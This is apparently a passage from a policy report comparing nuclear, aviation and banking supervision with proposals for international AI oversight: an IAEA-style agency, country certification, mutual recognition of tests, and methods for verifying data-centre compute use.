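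The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was an early failure of international bank supervision. Its parent company was in Luxembourg, much of its management was in London, and another large part of the bank was in the Cayman Islands, so no supervisor could see the whole bank. Several countries formed a college of supervisors in the late 1980s, but the bank continued a huge fraud until regulators closed it in July 1991. The following year, the Basel Committee said that every international bank should have a home supervisor able to oversee the entire group, and that other countries could restrict a bank that lacked one.

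| Field | Whom the international body examines | Who applies the penalty | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | States and their nuclear sites | Governments, sometimes through the Security Council | A state can refuse entry |
| Aviation | States' supervision of airlines | Countries that refuse flights or licences | A trusted regulator can be wrong |
| Banking | Members' adoption of the standards | National supervisors | A bank can spread itself across countries |

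### An international AI agency with inspectors

Academics, companies and political leaders began calling for an IAEA for AI in 2023. Such calls continued into September 2026, when AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported one. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the international chemical weapons inspectorate, also cited nuclear governance as a precedent.

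Under the most direct copy, states would declare their large AI data centres and admit inspectors to check that developers had followed agreed rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a 2025 proposal for the United States and China to begin negotiations immediately and set up an initial agency by 2028. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses Belfield's related plan for a non-proliferation treaty covering the most advanced AI chips.

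An AI agency modelled on the IAEA could enter a data centre in California, which the AI Office cannot do. But the IAEA cannot close a reactor or fine its operator, so an AI agency with the same powers would report a violation to its members, and the United States could veto any Security Council action against an American company.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that most assessments consider the IAEA remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring states, contrary to critics who call it a failure. It adds that the first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. An AI agency could likewise begin with a narrow task, such as confirming where the largest chip clusters are, and gain powers later. The IAEA's history suggests that such growth is possible but may be slow, since the Additional Protocol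 came in 1997, 40 years after the agency was founded.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues prefer the aviation model. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving national regulators to supervise the companies. To qualify, a country might have to license three things:

- the development and release of models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations
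- companies that use more than a certain amount of computing power for training
- data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips.

Certified countries would refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to them. To keep their own certificates, they would have to write these restrictions into national law. The restrictions would then apply automatically, whereas sanctions usually depend on governments finding the political will to impose them each time. A government that wanted to exempt an ally would have to change its law.

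The plan would also affect a company that keeps a dangerous model for its own use and has no customers in Europe. The company's government may want to protect the country's other exports and supply of chips, and would have to supervise the company to do so.

Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Kenya, for example, would then not need to hire its own testers, though it would still have to enforce the rules. Developers' home countries would carry out the most sensitive inspections themselves, which reduces the risk that foreign officials learn trade secrets. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major countries could start it. The plan excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

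The trade restrictions are the hardest part. The EU could ban Kyrgyz airlines with little disruption to its own travellers, but banning imports of products made with American AI would affect a large share of its economy. Customs officers would also have to know which model had helped design a car or write its software, and models are hard to trace once companies have built them into products. Restricting chips would be easier, because few companies make them and each chip is a physical object, but the United States controls much of that supply, and other countries could hardly force it to sanction itself.

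### Four kinds of institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions, each with a different role. By late 2026, existing efforts did part of the work of three of them.

| Proposed institution | Its work | A model for it | Closest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what scientists know about risks and benefits | The UN's climate panel | UN Scientific Panel |
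| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO or the IAEA | None |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries | China's planned cooperation organisation, in part |
| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers computing power and access to models | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Network of testing institutes, in part |

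Only the governance organisation would oversee anyone. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, from self-reporting to data-centre inspections. The collaborative could help by offering AI or computing power to countries that accept the rules, much as the nuclear treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology. This might appeal to the many governments that asked for chips and training in Geneva, but it would not attract the United States, which already has both. A collaborative that shared the most capable models could also spread their dangerous abilities.

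### Accepting another regulator's tests

Countries could also recognise one another's evaluations without creating a new organisation. Since 2019 the EU and the United States have generally relied on each other's inspections of factories that make human medicines, so the same factory does not need two visits. Kenya, for example, could require by law that a recognised regulator test an AI model before anyone sells it there. The AI Office would test the model in its usual way, and Kenya could enforce the requirement without its own laboratory.

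Kenya would need to know that its citizens were getting the version the Office had tested, with the same safeguards. It would also need the test results, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules might prevent the Office from sharing them without the developer's consent. The Office tests for risks to Europe, so a practical agreement would let Kenya accept its tests for cyberattacks and weapons and require a local test for other risks.

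The regulators would also have to agree on which models to test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most governments address similar subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define the models or systems they cover, only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. The AI Office has also not yet announced any evaluations that other regulators could recognise.

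### How to check a data centre

Any agreement on AI training needs a way to catch countries that break it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides this problem into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that developers used computing power as they declared, and that nobody is secretly using large numbers of chips. The paper considers operations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

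They describe six methods:

| Method | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip did | The chip's manufacturer might have tampered with it |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Work that differs from the declaration | They may require new hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Computing power the developer has not accounted for | Inspectors need trusted computers to repeat some of the work |
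| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Few employees may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and declares that it spent a month answering customers' questions. Inspectors repeat a random sample of that work on a computer they trust, to check that it was real. They compare the declared total with the electricity use recorded by the power meters. If 30% of the computing power is missing from the declaration, the chips could have performed nearly 8×10^24 undeclared operations that month. After 39 days, the undeclared operations could exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. The real calculation would be less exact,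 because chips rarely work at full speed and different tasks use different amounts of power.

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in such checks, and that each method could catch what another missed. But they expect that cheats could get around the chip features and external devices until engineers have done much more work on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also covers ways to check that evaluation results are authentic, which would matter to a country that had to trust a test on a model it could not see.

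Even perfect monitoring would confirm only that a country had followed the rule, not that a model trained with less than 10^25 operations was safe or that the required test measured the right danger.

### Can inspectors count AI as they count uranium?

A nuclear bomb requires roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, which takes specialised equipment to produce. Inspectors can detect whether any has been removed from a building by weighing what remains. A similar check would not reveal the theft of an AI model, because a thief can copy its weights onto a disk and leave the original unchanged.

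According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an IAEA for AI faces a basic problem because nuclear inspectors can draw conclusions from physical measurements, but no equivalent measurements exist for AI capabilities. Russian researcher Vadim Kozyulin told Lenta.ru in October that an AI version of the agency was unlikely because the spread of the technology was hard to control.

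Supporters can answer that inspectors should count chips instead of model weights. The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips, a building to hold them and a lot of electricity. Running thousands of agents also takes many chips, so an agreement could cover a developer's large-scale use of a model after training.

That answer works best for the newest and largest models. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2026 would cost about $1 million to match in 2030. Inspectors might then have to find a few dozen chips instead of thousands.

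An agency could still be worthwhile if it gave governments time to prepare. Dangerous abilities usually appear first in expensive models, and governments could repair software or prepare for biological attacks before cheaper models catch up. The agency's usefulness depends on how long that takes. An open-weight model reportedly matched Mythos Preview's hacking abilities after about five months, which may be enough time to fix some of the most important software, but not every hospital's computers.

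### Would the strongest states agree?

Nuclear safeguards exempt the most powerful countries from much of what they require of others. In the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain), the IAEA applies safeguards only to selected facilities, according to NEI Magazine. The same five countries have vetoes in the Security Council, and countries without nuclear weapons have long objected to this unequal treatment.

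Copying that exemption would make little sense for AI because the United States and China have most of the computing power. If both kept inspectors out of most of their data centres, the agency would mainly inspect countries that could not train the most dangerous models.

The nuclear powers supported safeguards because all five wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Trager and colleagues think the strongest states' interests diverge more over AI, since each might use inspections to learn about its rivals' best companies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 left much less doubt about nuclear weapons.

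These differences may not be permanent. The United States and China share an interest in preventing catastrophes and keeping dangerous abilities from terrorists. Baker and colleagues note that Washington and Moscow cooperated after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and suggest that an AI-enabled attack or a near miss could lead the United States and China to do the same. That is plausible, but the Hugging Face break-in produced only a communication channel between Washington and Beijing. Governments that wait for a worse incident will want inspection methods that already work, which is a good reason to develop them before there is a treaty.

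Confidential inspections might also reduce the fear of spying. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider intelligence from national governments and limited which staff could see it. An AI agency could similarly let inspectors learn whether a training run broke a rule without showing them the code. Baker and colleagues treat this as an unsolved engineering problem.

### The case against a global regulator

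Some critics object to a global regulator even if the strongest states would accept one. A body with access to every large data centre would hold a vast amount of sensitive information. If the monitoring devices could also shut chips down, its leaders, or a government that gained control of them, could disable a rival's companies or another country's public services. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action and monitoring only very large computing projects. An agency that could only inspect and report, as the IAEA does, would be safer in this respect, but states could ignore it more easily.

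Global rules also tend to be slow. The Basel Committee agreed a major package of banking rules in December 2017, to take effect in 2022. The EU applied most of it in January 2025, while American regulators still had only a draft. Over the same seven years, AI went from models that could barely write a coherent paragraph to ones that could write working programs. Ho and colleagues suggest relying on faster expert bodies for detailed standards. A treaty could, for instance, require "an approved test for biological weapons" and let specialists replace the test each year.

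The most serious danger of a global standard may be that every country adopts the same mistake. In 1988 the Basel Committee let banks hold no capital against loans to the governments of mostly wealthy countries, treating those loans as free of risk. European rules kept this treatment for euro-area governments, including Greece. When Greece restructured its debt in 2012, private creditors lost more than half of the face value of their bonds, and the losses helped bring down Laiki, the second-largest bank in Cyprus. If every country relied on one flawed test of whether a model could help make a pathogen, developers everywhere could release models that the test had wrongly passed.

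*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes instead that governments authorise several private organisations to certify developers, and give legal protection to developers that choose to be certified. Competing certifiers could try different tests and learn from each other's mistakes. But a developer could choose the most lenient certifier, or stay out of the scheme if it did not want the legal protection.

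A global minimum that countries may exceed, as aviation already has, would keep some of this variety. The second 737 MAX crash was on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the EU on 12 March, and the FAA, which had certified it, on 13 March. If the power to ground the aircraft had belonged only to the FAA or a world regulator, China and the EU would have had to wait for its decision.
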